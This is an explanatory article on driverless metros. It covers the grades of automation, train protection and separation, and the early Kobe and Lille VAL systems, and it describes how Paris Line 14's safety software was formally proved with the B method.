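# Driverless Metros and Grades of Automation: Full Autonomy in Closed Environments

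## How trains are kept apart, and what each grade of automation hands to the machine

A driverless metro is an urban railway whose trains carry passengers with nobody in a driving cab. The most automated lines need no staff on the train at all, so their trains are among the few machines that can carry the public every day with no one on board to take over. Computers set the route, drive the train, stop it at the platform and work the doors, while a small team in a control centre supervises the line. The first driverless city lines opened in the early 1980s, and dozens of cities now have one.

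Engineers place every metro, automated or not, on a scale of grades of automation (GoA) from 0 to 4. At GoA4, called unattended train operation (UTO), the train runs, opens its doors and handles faults with no staff needed on board. The grades are hard to understand without knowing the older systems they build on, because much of what keeps driverless trains from colliding was already used on railways with drivers.

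### What a driver does

A metro driver obeys the signals, accelerates, stops at a mark at the next station, opens the doors, checks that nobody is stuck in them, closes them and leaves. *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011) reports three linked studies of what else drivers contributed on the Helsinki metro, which the city then planned to automate fully by 2014. Drivers anticipated and interpreted events around the train as well as reacting to them, and they were an important link between the different parties in the metro system. The researchers concluded that an automated line could lose quality of service and run into safety problems if nothing replaced these roles. The studies cover only one metro, and they are more useful for identifying what automation needs to replace than for predicting what will go wrong.

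Britain's railway safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, addresses much the same concern in its guidance, *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024). The regulator tells operators who want to run trains without staff to consider how else they will notice track defects, failed equipment and severe weather, and how they will respond to passengers' behaviour. Under the guidance, the whole system must do at least as well as one with human drivers and signallers.

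### Protection, driving and supervision

Three systems control the trains on an automated metro. Automatic train protection (ATP), the safety-critical system, enforces speed limits and keeps trains apart, braking them when necessary. It also guards against trains passing red signals or running over wrongly set points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train, accelerating, braking and stopping at platforms within the limits that ATP enforces. Automatic train supervision, in the control centre, follows the timetable, requests routes and evens out the gaps between trains. Controllers use it to manage the service.

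In principle, automatic train operation (ATO) can perform badly without endangering anyone, provided that automatic train protection (ATP) works. If ATO accelerates for too long, ATP applies the brakes. If ATO brakes a little late, the train overshoots its stopping point and the passengers wait. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 62290-1 (IEC, 2025) makes the same distinction. It gives holding a train near a target speed as an example of control that is not safety-related, and commanding the emergency brakes when the train exceeds its limit as an example of control that is. Designers can therefore reserve the most expensive safety proof for ATP, the smaller of the two systems.

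The same protection can apply when a person drives the train. On Washington's Metrorail in 2009, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, an operator could drive manually or leave acceleration and braking to the automatic control. In either mode, a constant speed command of 0 mph stopped the train. With the control centre's permission, an operator in manual mode could proceed without speed commands at up to 14 mph.

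Because driving and protection are separate, a train can run normally with its automatic train protection (ATP) switched off. This happened in Washington on 14 November 2024, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *W-0389 Automatic Train Protection Safety Event at Addison Road Station* (2025). After a routine test in the early hours, a mechanic sealed one car's ATP switch in the cut-out position. The yard operator who later coupled that car into a train didn't notice, and neither did two train operators in their required pre-departure inspections. Controllers also missed it, although their display showed the car numbers in white, which indicates that ATP is cut out.

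The Commission says the train carried passengers for nearly an hour and a half without protection against collision or derailment. In its own investigation, included in the same document, Metrorail appears to count only the last leg, which lasted minutes. Nobody was hurt. When the second operator did report the fault, the controller sent the train on at restricted speed but failed to give it an absolute block, an older form of protection that allows only one train in a section of track at a time.

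An unattended train has no operator to make that inspection, so an interlock replaces it. An interlock is a mechanism that prevents an action until the system has proved some condition. Under the Office of Rail and Road's principles, a GoA4 train entering service must be unable to move, even when the signalling has authorised it, until its onboard control system positively confirms that movement is safe. There must also be no outstanding emergency alarm and no maintenance restriction on the train, and the system must have proof that every external door is closed and locked. At a platform, the proof must also cover any platform-edge barriers and the gap between them and the train.

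### What happens when equipment breaks

Railway engineers assume that equipment will break, so they try to design it so that a fault leads to the safe condition. This is called fail-safe design, and the classic method is the closed-circuit principle. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Principle, closed circuit* (1968), part of the US railway rules, defines it as the use of a normally live circuit that, when interrupted, makes whatever it controls "assume its most restrictive condition".

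The track circuit is the standard example of fail-safe design. A low current runs through the two rails of a section of track and holds up a relay at the far end. While the relay is up, the signalling treats the section as empty. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, so the current bypasses the relay and the relay drops. A cut wire or a dead power supply also drops the relay, and a broken rail usually does too. In every case, the signalling treats the track as occupied and holds the next train back. Emergency brakes commonly work on the same principle. Air pressure or an electric current holds them off, and they come on if it is lost.

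The principle only protects against faults that resemble a loss of current, so a fault that produces what looks like a healthy signal can go undetected, as one did in Washington in 2009.

Fail-safe design also requires a safe condition to fall back to. The US regulation *49 CFR part 236 subpart I PTC Systems*, which governs positive train control, a protection system for main lines, defines a safe state as one that, when the system fails, cannot cause death, injury, illness or damage. A metro train, unlike an aircraft in flight, can normally reach such a state by stopping and keeping its brakes on. The train rests on rails and needs no power to stay where it is, ATP keeps the trains behind it away, and the passengers are inside a closed vehicle.

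If a train is on fire, however, stopping in a tunnel puts its passengers in about the worst place available, so the British principles make the effect of the passenger alarm depend on where the train is. If any part of the train is still in the platform, the alarm stops it. Between stations, the alarm alerts the controllers, who direct the train to the next suitable stopping point, where staff and emergency services can reach it. A train with a known fire may not enter a tunnel or station unless an authorised person has judged it safe and recorded why. IEC 62290-1 defines a "non-stopping area" as one that a train may enter only if it can clear it completely, and a "safe place", such as a station or a refuge on the line, as one where people can leave the train with minimum risk.

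A stalled train becomes dangerous more slowly. After a while in a dark tunnel, some passengers will open a door and climb down, perhaps beside a live rail or onto a track where trains are running. The Office of Rail and Road therefore wants door sensors that, when activated, bring the train to an emergency stop, discharge the electrical supply and alert controllers so that other trains stop too. It also requires voice contact with every carriage, even during a power failure, and an evacuation plan for every part of the system, with timings, that works at least as well as having staff on board. Some trains can "limp home" in a reduced mode, but for the others the operator must make the track safe and send people in on foot. The time available to do this depends on where the train has stopped.

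### The distance between two trains

A following train must be able to stop before it reaches the one in front. The distance this takes has two parts, the stretch it covers before the brakes bite and the stretch it covers while braking:

distance = v × t + v² / (2 × b)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time of the equipment and b the guaranteed braking rate. At 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), with a reaction time of 2 seconds and a braking rate of 1.0 m/s², the first part is 44 m and the second 247 m, about 291 m in all. The second part grows with the square of the speed, so at 40 km/h the total is only 84 m.

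Safety depends on using the guaranteed braking rate. A train will probably stop sooner on a dry day with every brake working, but the calculation has to use what IEC calls a safe braking model, which allows for a combination of worst-case influences and failures. If wet rails or a failed brake unit mean that the designer can guarantee only 0.7 m/s², the 291 m becomes 397 m. The British regulator considers poor grip serious enough to require an unattended system to detect it and alert the controllers. The calculation also cautiously assumes that the train ahead is already standing still, ignoring the distance that train would need to stop.

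Traditional signalling keeps trains a safe stopping distance apart by dividing the track into fixed blocks, detecting whether each is occupied, and letting no second train into an occupied one. The equipment detects only that a train is somewhere in the block, so the following train must be able to stop before the block begins, even when the tail of the train ahead is about to leave at the far end. With 300 m blocks, the gap between them is then the 291 m stopping distance plus the 300 m block, nearly 600 m, and about half of it adds no safety. A train takes 13.5 seconds to cover the extra 300 m at 80 km/h and 27 seconds at 40 km/h, so the most time is lost where trains move slowly, around stations, which is also where a busy line usually has its bottleneck.

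Moving block removes most of the surplus. Each train works out its own position and reports it continuously by radio. Wayside computers give the following train a movement authority, which is permission to run up to a point just short of the last reported tail of the train ahead. That point advances as the train ahead moves. The gap falls to 291 m plus a margin for errors in position. If the reports stop, the point stays where it was and the following train brakes to a halt before it, which applies the closed-circuit principle to radio.

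Such equipment is usually called communications-based train control (CBTC). IEEE 1474.1, a standard from the US-based engineering society IEEE (2025), defines it by three features: precise train location that does not depend on track circuits, continuous two-way data links, and processors on the train and beside the track that can carry out ATP. ATO and automatic supervision are optional, so a line with CBTC can still have a driver at the controls. CBTC has weaknesses that track circuits don't. A train cannot report its position if its radio or computer fails, and if a train split, a rear position calculated from the front end would be wrong. Lines therefore often keep some detection equipment in the track as a second source of location data.

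IEC 62290-1 sets out the concepts and basic functions of control systems for urban lines from GoA1 to GoA4. It covers both new lines and existing lines that get new signalling, and transport authorities can use the series as a baseline when inviting bids. A separate risk analysis for each line determines how safe each function must be. The third edition, published in April 2025, replaced the 2014 edition. The three technical changes that IEC lists as significant are modest: the new edition revises the diagram of the system's surroundings, removes external equipment for which the series sets no requirements, and adds equipment for which it does, such as train-washing machines.

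The marked-up text shows more relevant changes. The 2014 edition allowed trains to be located by wayside equipment or by their own reports. In the new edition, trains locate themselves and wayside detection is optional. The new edition also drops level crossings from the list of what a guideway includes. It removes the phrase requiring the transport authority to decide on hazard analysis "in agreement with the authority having jurisdiction", though national law may still require that agreement.

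### The grades, function by function

A separate standard, IEC 62267 (IEC, 2009), covers safety for driverless and unattended trains that run on their own track. Most accounts of the grades come from a table in this standard. The version below simplifies its wording.

| Function | GoA0: on sight | GoA1: non-automated | GoA2: semi-automated | GoA3: driverless | GoA4: unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
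| Safe route | Staff (points partly system) | System | System | System | System |
| Safe separation of trains | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by system | System | System | System |
| Acceleration and braking | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
| Preventing collision with obstacles | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Preventing collision with people | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
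| Passenger doors | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Preventing injury between cars or at the platform gap | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Safe conditions for starting | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Putting trains into and out of service | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Supervising the train's condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
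| Detecting and handling emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff or both |

The Office of Rail and Road's copy of this table differs from the original only in assigning acceleration and braking at GoA2 to staff rather than to the system. The original must be right, since both are automated under the IEC's written definition of GoA2.

At GoA0 the driver has full responsibility and must go slowly enough to stop within the distance visible ahead. By the calculation above, a driver who can see 84 m ahead may go no faster than 40 km/h. At GoA1 the signalling sets routes and keeps trains apart, so the driver no longer has to drive by sight to avoid other trains. The signalling also supervises the driver's speed to some extent, but the driver still works the controls and watches the track.

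GoA2 introduces automatic train operation (ATO). The driver stays in the front cab, watches for people and obstacles, and usually makes sure the train leaves each platform safely. Drivers therefore do less but are still responsible for the train, which causes problems. The *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), from the EU rail research programme Europe's Rail, examines the step from GoA1 to GoA2. A desk analysis of Swedish conditions found that drivers become monitors and are more exposed to underload, boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. In a Dutch simulation with human participants, the workload of traffic and network controllers rose because the information from ATO did not fit their existing systems and procedures. Neither result comes from a driverless metro, but both count against the assumption that each higher grade leaves people with less to do.

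At GoA3, staff still travel on the train and may work the doors, but they do not drive and are not responsible for watching the track ahead. This is arguably the largest step in the table, because the system now has to deal with people and objects on the track that are not part of the railway and do not report their position. GoA4 takes the remaining duties away from onboard staff: operating the doors, bringing trains into service, monitoring their condition and handling emergencies.

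### What the grades do not measure

ERA's *Grade of Automation* (2023), a glossary entry in which the EU Agency for Railways adapts IEC's wording to main lines, defines a grade as the result of "sharing responsibility for given basic functions" between staff and system. The scale therefore doesn't measure how intelligent the machine is. Where the table assigns a function to the "system", it means only that some technical arrangement performs it. For preventing collisions with people, the safeguards in IEC 62267 include physical barriers along the track, controlled doors at the platform ends and intrusion detectors. Even a fence with no ability to detect people can be a large part of the reason a line qualifies for GoA4.

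The braking calculation shows why driverless metros rely so heavily on fences. For a train at 80 km/h to stop in time, an onboard sensor has to recognise an obstacle 291 m away, often round a bend in a tunnel. Under the British principles, trains should have onboard obstacle detection where safety needs it and so far as is reasonably practicable, with a range that increases with speed. When the regulator wants an empty GoA4 train to check a line, it requires the train to run slowly enough to stop in time once its detector recognises an obstacle. At 25 km/h, a detection range of 38 m is enough, on the same assumptions as before.

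A grade also describes how a railway runs its trains, even though its equipment may be capable of a higher grade. London's Docklands Light Railway opened in 1987 with a member of staff on each train and is nominally GoA3. According to the Office of Rail and Road, its technology would allow GoA4 if required.

People still help run a GoA4 railway. The last row of the table allows for staff in the control centre, and the British principles give them many duties. A fire alarm or a passenger alarm must immediately bring up the relevant camera picture on the controller's screen. Passengers in every carriage must be able to speak to a controller. If an obstacle detector stops a train, the train may continue only after an authorised and competent person has recorded the suspected cause, how it was resolved, and that it is safe to continue. The regulator asks for nearly the same record when doors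 repeatedly fail to close or a passenger forces one open. After more than 24 hours without unattended service, the operator must send something other than a passenger-carrying unattended train over the whole line before passengers return.

A person can also take over the driving remotely. In *Automation in Railway*, Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich describe a new role of remote train operator at GoA3 and GoA4, which they are studying at the German Aerospace Center. The British principles allow a controller with a clear view of the track ahead to recover a failed train remotely at limited speed. In rare events, a GoA4 line thus relies on the judgement of people who are some kilometres away and see the train through cameras.

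### Proof, and the closed environment

IEC 62267 gives a minimum list of hazardous situations, derived from asking what a driver or attendant would otherwise have done, and describes safeguards that existing lines use. It does not require a safeguard for every hazard. Each new line still needs its own risk analysis, and the railway and its safety regulator decide together which risks they will tolerate.

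Safety integrity level 4 (SIL 4) is the strictest class of railway safety function, with a tolerable rate of about one dangerous failure in 100 million to one billion hours. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years, so engineers can't demonstrate such a rate in a trial run and have to argue for it from the design and from how they built and checked it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. If the use or the environment changes, engineers have to make the argument again.

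That last condition is far easier to meet on a metro than in most places because a metro is a closed environment. Its designers fix its boundary, its routes and the actions a train can take, and enforce these limits physically or technically. There are three kinds of closure, and a transport system can have one without the others.

The first is a sealed track. IEC 62267 applies only to an exclusive guideway, which a single transport system uses without interference from others. It excludes intercity and main-line services, which it describes as generally running through rural areas for part of their routes. The track does not have to be completely sealed, however, as the standard has provisions for open platforms with detection equipment and even for level crossings.

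A railway can have a fixed set of routes without being fenced. A train cannot swerve. It goes where the points send it, and the interlocking prevents points and signals from being set in unsafe combinations. Engineers can list and check every route on a metro and every pair of routes that conflict. Hunter and McDermid (2022), in *Investigating Human Error Within GoA-2 Metro Lines*, expect automation to go more smoothly on rail than on road because the surroundings of a vehicle on a set path are easier to account for.

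The third kind is a fixed task with a safe state. A metro train runs from one defined place to another with listed stops on the way, and it doesn't have to choose a destination or find a new route. If anything is in doubt, it can stop, although stopping can be dangerous during a fire or when it leaves passengers stranded.

Trains may run unattended only while the track is sealed. The Office of Rail and Road does not let a train continue in unattended train operation (UTO) once a trespasser is known or reasonably suspected to be on the track. Trains that routinely run unattended must normally stop when railway workers have to be near them. If a test requires the trains to move, they may do so only in a restricted mode designed to protect the workers.

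## Kobe and Lille, 1981 to 1983: the first driverless city lines

Metros automated driving well before they removed staff from the cab. Between 1952 and 1956, a prototype train in Paris carried passengers on a 770 m shuttle, driving itself once someone, often a passenger, pressed a start button. London began a trial of automatic driving on part of the Central line in 1964. On 1 September 1968 it opened the Victoria line, a new full-scale metro line built for automatic driving.

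Victoria line trains picked up two sets of signals from the running rails. One was a continuous safety signal, and if a train lost it, a valve tripped and stopped the train. Commands to start, stop or change speed came through the other rail, only where a train needed them. The equipment already separated protection from driving. The operator still worked the doors, started the train by pressing two buttons at once, and took charge in an emergency. A driverless line needed another way to handle each of these duties and to watch the track.

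Driverless trains first ran on confined sites such as airports, according to the Institute of Electrical Engineers of Japan's *Realisation of unmanned operation of urban public transportation system*. Such a site usually has a single owner, who can fence off a short route without anyone else's permission. The trains at Montreal's 1967 world's fair also ran automatically, but with a driver in the cab to reassure passengers.

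### Kobe's Port Island Line

The Port Island Line in Kobe and the Nanko Port Town Line in Osaka, both designed for trains without crew, opened in 1981. The International Association of Public Transport recognises them as the world's first unmanned urban public transport. The Kobe line did not run fully unattended until 1 August 1982, according to the website Japan Trains Live.

The Kobe line links the city centre with Port Island, a man-made island in the harbour. Its light vehicles can take curves of 30 m radius and gradients of 5%, so the builders could run the guideway between buildings and over expressways. Every station had full-height platform screen doors, barriers along the platform edge that open only when a train has stopped correctly behind them. According to WordDisk's *Port Island Line*, trains on the island ran only counter-clockwise around a single-track loop, so in normal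 running they could not meet head-on there.

The engineers had to draw up design standards for unmanned operation. They equipped the control centre to manage all the trains as a group, monitor the equipment for abnormal conditions, and operate it remotely when something went wrong. The Institute of Electrical Engineers of Japan reports that later lines in Japan and abroad kept this basic design as the hardware changed. The experience also helped Japan lead the hazard analysis that became a main element of IEC 62267, the safety standard for driverless lines.

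In the Kobe line's first months, an exposition held on the island from March to September 1981 brought far more passengers than forecast. Trains often stopped automatically or failed to depart, and Japan Trains Live reports public criticism.

### Why Lille wanted small trains

In 1970 the public body developing a new town east of Lille, in northern France, wanted a line that could carry about 6,000 passengers an hour in each direction, with short waits and plenty of seats. According to *Interim Assessment of the VAL Automated Guideway Transit System* (Anagnostopoulos, 1981), the reasoning was that frequent service at low demand made economic sense only with small trains, and small trains made economic sense only if they ran without drivers. The resulting system, VAL (*véhicule automatique léger*, light automated vehicle), came from the French company Matra.

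A VAL train has two permanently coupled cars, each 12.7 m long and about 2 m wide, and normally carries 124 people. Running one train a minute gives a capacity of 7,440 passengers an hour. Conventional trains carrying 620 people every five minutes would provide the same capacity with a fifth of the departures, but the average wait would rise from half a minute to two and a half minutes. With a driver on each train, the one-minute service would have needed at least 32 drivers on duty at the peak. Lille planned for about 80 people in all to operate and maintain the line, which would run 20 hours a day.

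Small trains also reduce construction costs because they fit narrow tunnels and short stations. Engineers from the Paris metro operator estimated that VAL would cost 15% less to build than a conventional metro and 30% less to run. But the trade publication Railway Technology describes VAL's infrastructure as relatively expensive to build.

Both lines were new, so the cities could design the stations, guideway and trains together and had no existing drivers to displace. In Lille, the recorded public pressure was about the route. Public inquiries added two stations and moved a kilometre of elevated guideway to ground level or into shallow tunnel, which delayed the opening by two years. Lille's first passengers travelled in 1983, more than two years after Kobe's.

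### The signal a VAL train had to keep receiving

VAL runs on rubber tyres over concrete, which gives enough grip to guarantee emergency braking at 1.8 m/s². At that rate, a train travelling at 60 km/h stops within 77 m once braking begins, compared with 139 m at 1.0 m/s². But rubber tyres can't connect two rails electrically, so the designers couldn't use ordinary track circuits to detect trains.

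Instead, each train continuously transmitted a presence signal, which wire loops in the guideway picked up block by block. Unlike a failed track circuit, a failed transmitter could make an occupied block appear empty. VAL's wayside equipment therefore checked trains in and out of blocks in sequence. If a presence signal vanished, or a train entered an occupied block or rolled back into the block behind, the equipment raised an alarm and triggered emergency braking. Ultrasonic beams across the track at stations, terminals and the boundaries between groups of blocks independently detected any train that interrupted them.

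A transmission line along the guideway conveyed speed limits to the train. The line crossed over itself at intervals, and equipment on the train detected each crossover. The designers spaced the crossovers in proportion to the permitted speed, so that a train travelling at that speed passed one every 0.30 seconds, or every 5 m at 60 km/h. The driving equipment adjusted the train's speed to keep the interval at 0.30 seconds, while separate safety equipment applied the emergency brakes if the interval fell below 0.27 seconds. A clock that ran fast would overstate the interval and could hide excess speed, so the safety check used two clocks of different types.

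The same line carried what the designers called the safe frequency. A train could run only while it received this carrier signal, and two audible-range tones added to it told the train which speed programme to follow and in which direction to go. Suppose that one train is standing in block 3 and another enters block 2:

1. The wayside equipment registers block 3 as occupied and changes the programme tone in block 2 from 572 Hz to 463.5 Hz.
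2. The second train now follows the crossovers of another wire, whose spacing shrinks towards a stopping point short of block 3. It brakes normally and stops there.
3. If it fails to slow down, it passes the crossovers too quickly and the emergency brakes come on.
4. When the first train leaves block 3, the tone returns to 572 Hz and the second train restarts by itself.

The system also followed the closed-circuit principle here. The train made an emergency stop if it lost the safe frequency altogether or lost the direction tone. If it lost only the programme tone, it could creep at no more than 0.8 m/s on some stretches and stopped everywhere else.

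In August 1980 a US team watched Matra test these protections with the first two production trains. In one test the engineers crossed two leads, so that a train treated the order to slow down as an order to run normally. It accelerated past the point where it should have begun to brake, and the emergency brakes stopped it. In another they disconnected the speed measurement, and the train overran its stopping point in the station but did not enter the occupied block beyond. Anagnostopoulos concludes that VAL's design is safe under "all perceivable conditions", but the tests covered only anticipated faults. The US team also had not examined the French safety studies thoroughly and took most of its technical description from Matra.

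### Stopping at a door

Platform doors make stopping more difficult, because the train's doors have to line up with openings in a wall. On VAL, pairs of aluminium plates on the guideway marked three points: where to begin slowing, where to end that phase, and where to begin the final approach. The gap between the plates differed at each point, so the train could distinguish the points. A toothed wheel measured the train's progress in steps of 3.81 mm.

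The train doors were 1.3 m wide and the platform doors 1.6 m, so a train could stop 15 cm off its mark either way and still leave the whole doorway clear. The specification allowed 30 cm. When trains approached unusually slowly in tests, several missed their marks by 40 cm or more, and one by 60 cm.

Before opening the train doors, the safety equipment had to detect zero speed and receive a signal available only at the correct position. Two separate indications also had to agree on which side to open. While the platform doors were open, the station's safe frequency was off, so the train could not leave. When testers unlocked a door in the platform wall as a train approached, the same interlock triggered an emergency stop about 25 m short of the station.

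### Tasks that the design removed

VAL's designers relied on an exclusive guideway and a wall with doors along each platform to keep people off the track, rather than building a machine to watch for them as a driver would. The trains' obstacle detector was a pressure-sensitive bar at the front that applied the emergency brakes after the train had hit something. This could limit the damage from an object on the track, but not save a person who had got past the barriers.

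The designers treated some other duties in the same way. Lille embedded heating wires in the elevated running surfaces to keep ice off, so the trains didn't need a driver to brake earlier in icy conditions. It also built a walkway along the guideway, level with the train floor, so that passengers could leave a stranded train without staff helping them down. Anagnostopoulos reports that a full train could empty onto it in 20 seconds. Because of the walkway, the passenger alarm could stop the train wherever it was. Pulling the handle also stopped all the other trains, cut the power to the track and, after a delay, unlocked the doors. But the handle was in the ceiling, out of reach of anyone in a wheelchair.

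Removing a task in this way requires more concrete and glass, but it leaves fewer ways for the control system to fail. Where the designers automated a task instead, the result depended on how well the machine did it. An attendant can see a hand caught in a door, but VAL's doors would not reopen for anything narrower than 5 cm. They closed with a force of about 980 newtons, seven times the US limit for lift doors. The US team warned that the doors could injure a small child and called for a redesign.

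### The control centre and the hundred-hour test

Lille's controllers managed the service without driving the trains. Their computers could lengthen a station stop, slow a train to even out the intervals, or add and withdraw trains, but no command from the control centre could bypass the train protection system. If the centre sent nothing, trains and stations could keep operating on preset values. Each train reported its condition every 1.3 seconds, and cameras showed controllers the unstaffed platforms.

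When a train broke down, controllers could order the one behind to approach at 0.8 m/s, couple automatically and push it to the next station. In the 1980 tests this worked on a 4.5% uphill gradient. Much of the equipment was duplicated, and controllers could choose whether a train needed clearance from both sets or only one before it could run. Requiring both was safer, but requiring only one kept the service going when a set had failed.

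Matra's contract required the system to be available 96% of the time when it qualified for service and 98% a year later. As a preliminary check, one train ran on the test track for 20 hours a day over five days in August 1980, covering 1,363 km. It had 198 malfunctions that caused delays, about one every 7 km. Engineers fixed one recurring fault after the first day, and about 70% of the remaining malfunctions came from poor communication between train and station. Some left the doors shut, and others sent the train on a round trip without stopping at a station. Availability rose from 90.9% on the first day to 99.7% on the last, when the train lost four minutes in total.

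Anagnostopoulos infers from that last day that four trains could reach 98% availability. The arithmetic works if the trains fail independently and any failure counts against the whole system, since 0.997 to the fourth power is 0.988. The same calculation gives only 91% for the 32 trains of the peak service. One good day with one train was therefore encouraging but weak evidence, especially as Matra had not finished integrating the control system. Later accounts report 99.8% availability in service.

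### Larger trains, older lines and more software

Kobe and Lille showed that a city could run trains without crew on a sealed line, using equipment whose safety-critical checks were simple enough to test one by one. Lille's design also needed approval from a safety group of government bodies, the manufacturers, the operator, the fire and police services, and consumer representatives. By the time *Maintaining Safety in Automated Transit, The Val Experience* was published in 2001, the group had overseen VAL's safety for 23 years.

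Lille's planners expected demand to reach 12,000 to 15,000 passengers an hour in each direction by the start of the 21st century, but single trains could carry at most 9,600 in practice. Line 1's platforms were 26 m long, just enough for one train. According to Railway Technology, the builders made Line 2's platforms 52 m long from the outset so that they could take two trains coupled together.

An older metro would have been harder to automate because its platforms are usually open, its tunnels may have no walkway, and trains with drivers have to keep running while engineers install the new equipment. Platform walls were optional even on a new line, and Vancouver opened a driverless system without them in 1985.

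VAL's protection system needed only a few tones because a fixed block is either free or occupied. Running large trains closer together requires software that calculates how far each train may go. Engineers cannot adequately test such a system by crossing two leads and watching the brakes come on, so those who built Paris Line 14, which opened in 1998, had to find another way to show that theirs was safe.

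## Paris Line 14, 1998: proving the safety software correct

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened on 15 October 1998 with seven stations on 7.2 km of track. Its six-car trains could run 85 seconds apart and carry 25,000 passengers an hour in each direction, more than three times what Lille's small trains could carry at one a minute. These figures come from *B* (Pelhate, 2001), a presentation by the head of the safety software workshop at RATP, the Paris transport operator. Matra, the company behind VAL, supplied the control system, Météor. Matra's transport business later became part of Siemens. Computers on the trains and beside the track calculated how far each train could safely go, so passengers' lives depended on the software being correct.

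### Why testing was not enough

A relay fails because something physical happens to it, such as a coil burning out. Engineers can list such events and estimate how often the dangerous ones occur. A program doesn't wear out, but any mistake in it is there from opening day and takes effect whenever a particular combination of inputs comes up, perhaps for the first time after ten years. A second computer running the same program doesn't protect against such mistakes, because it fails in the same way at the same moment.

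Testers find such a mistake only if they try a combination that triggers it. Suppose a program compares four positions, the front and rear of a train and the two ends of a closed section of track, on a 7.2 km line measured in steps of 11 cm. Each position has about 65,000 possible values, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take more than half a million years, even for a single decision and ignoring everything that happened before it.

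RATP had already run into the problem with SACEM, a protection system it introduced in the late 1980s to run trains closer together on line A of the RER, the regional express network. *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems* (Chartier, 2007) describes SACEM as the first safety-critical computer system on a railway. Its developers wrote the software in the usual way, from a specification that Chartier calls ambiguous and incomplete, and nobody could be certain that the tests were sufficient.

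Engineers therefore went back over the finished program. They added to the code the conditions that had to hold before and after each part ran, rewrote the specification in mathematical notation, and proved, partly by hand, that the two agreed. According to Dollé (2007), a Siemens engineer writing in the magazine *Le Rail*, they found about 20 design errors, at great expense to RATP. Pelhate adds that the work delayed SACEM's entry into service by a year. *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP*, a later RATP presentation (Dmitrieva, 2014), reports ten unsafe bugs that testing had missed, so the rest of the 20 were presumably not dangerous.

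From the start, RATP required formal methods for Météor, meaning mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. Matra used the B method, invented by the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial.

### An invariant and its proof obligations

In B, engineers begin with an abstract model that describes the data, the operations that change the data, and the invariants, which are properties that must always hold. They then refine the model by writing more detailed versions until a tool can translate the result into an ordinary programming language. At every stage, a program called Atelier B generates proof obligations. These are the mathematical statements that must be true if the model is consistent and the more detailed version still does what the abstract one requires.

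A simplified example with two trains on one track shows what this involves. Measure positions in metres in the direction of travel. Let f be the front of the following train, L the limit up to which it may run, and r the rear of the train ahead. The invariant is:

f ≤ L ≤ r

As long as this holds, the following train cannot run into the one ahead. Engineers don't need to examine every sequence of movements to prove that it always holds. They prove that it holds at the start, and that each operation, beginning from any state in which it holds, leaves it holding. It must then survive any sequence of operations, however long. There are three operations to consider:

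1. **The train ahead moves forward by d metres.** Its rear is now at r + d, so the engineers must prove that L ≤ r + d. This follows at once from L ≤ r, provided that d is not negative.
2. **The following train moves forward by d metres.** They must prove that f + d ≤ L, and the invariant alone is not enough. A train 5 m short of its limit would pass it by moving 10 m. The operation needs a condition that the train may move only if f + d ≤ L.
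3. **The wayside computer issues a new limit.** The computer doesn't know r. It knows only p, the position that the train ahead last reported for its rear, so it sets L to p − m, where m is a safety margin. The engineers must prove that f ≤ p − m ≤ r.

Failed proof attempts are often the most useful. If the train ahead can roll back slightly when it starts on a slope, d can be negative and the first proof fails. Suppose the limit and the rear of the train ahead are both at 1,000 m. If that train rolls back 2 m, the following train has permission to run 2 m too far. The engineers must either establish that trains cannot roll back or set the limit further behind the train ahead.

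For the second operation, the engineers have to account for braking. A train that starts braking only when it reaches a limit will overrun it, so the onboard computer has to brake while a full stopping distance remains, which was 291 m at 80 km/h in the earlier calculation. In the third, p − m ≤ r is true only if the reported position never places the rear more than m metres too far forward. This is a requirement on the equipment that measures the train's position, so reasoning about the program cannot establish it, but the engineers have had to write it down in attempting the proof.

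### From the model to the code

Refinement replaces mathematical ideas with things a computer can handle. Dollé illustrates it with the rule that a train in a forbidden zone must apply its emergency brakes. The abstract model treats the train and the zone as two sets of positions, and the brakes come on exactly when the sets share a position. A railway engineer can compare this condition directly with the written rule.

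The refined version uses only four whole numbers. The train occupies positions a to b, and the zone runs from c to d. A chain of seven tests compares these numbers. If c > d, the zone is empty and the train need not brake. If b ≤ c, the train has not reached the zone and need not brake. Further tests cover the ways the two can overlap. This produces eight proof obligations, one for each test and one for the case where none applies.

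Dollé leaves the obligation for b ≤ c as an exercise, but it cannot be proved as printed. When the front of the train is exactly at the first position of the zone, b equals c. The two sets then share that position, so the abstract rule requires braking, but the refined version leaves the brakes off. The test should be b < c. The error may be a misprint or deliberate. A tester who tried only one train well short of the zone and another well inside it would have missed it.

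Matra's engineers did this refinement by hand for Météor. For New York's Canarsie line, which entered service in 2006, Siemens used a tool that derived 75% of the detailed model from the abstract one. Engineers still had to prove the result, so an error in the tool's output would have made a proof fail.

### What the proof took, and what it achieved

Météor's safety software had 1,150 B components and 115,000 lines of B, according to Pelhate. Tools translated the B code into 86,000 lines of Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical work. Behm, Benoit and colleagues (1999) presented the project in *Météor* as a successful large-scale use of B.

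The model generated 27,800 proof obligations. Atelier B proved about 92% of them automatically, and engineers had to guide it through the other 8.1%, which took 7.1 person-months, according to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a message to a system safety mailing list. That is about 2,250 proofs, or 16 per working day, so most of them cannot have been very deep. Mentré (2014) reports in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, another message in the discussion, that no obligation remained unproved. Pelhate puts the total cost at about the same as for software developed and tested conventionally.

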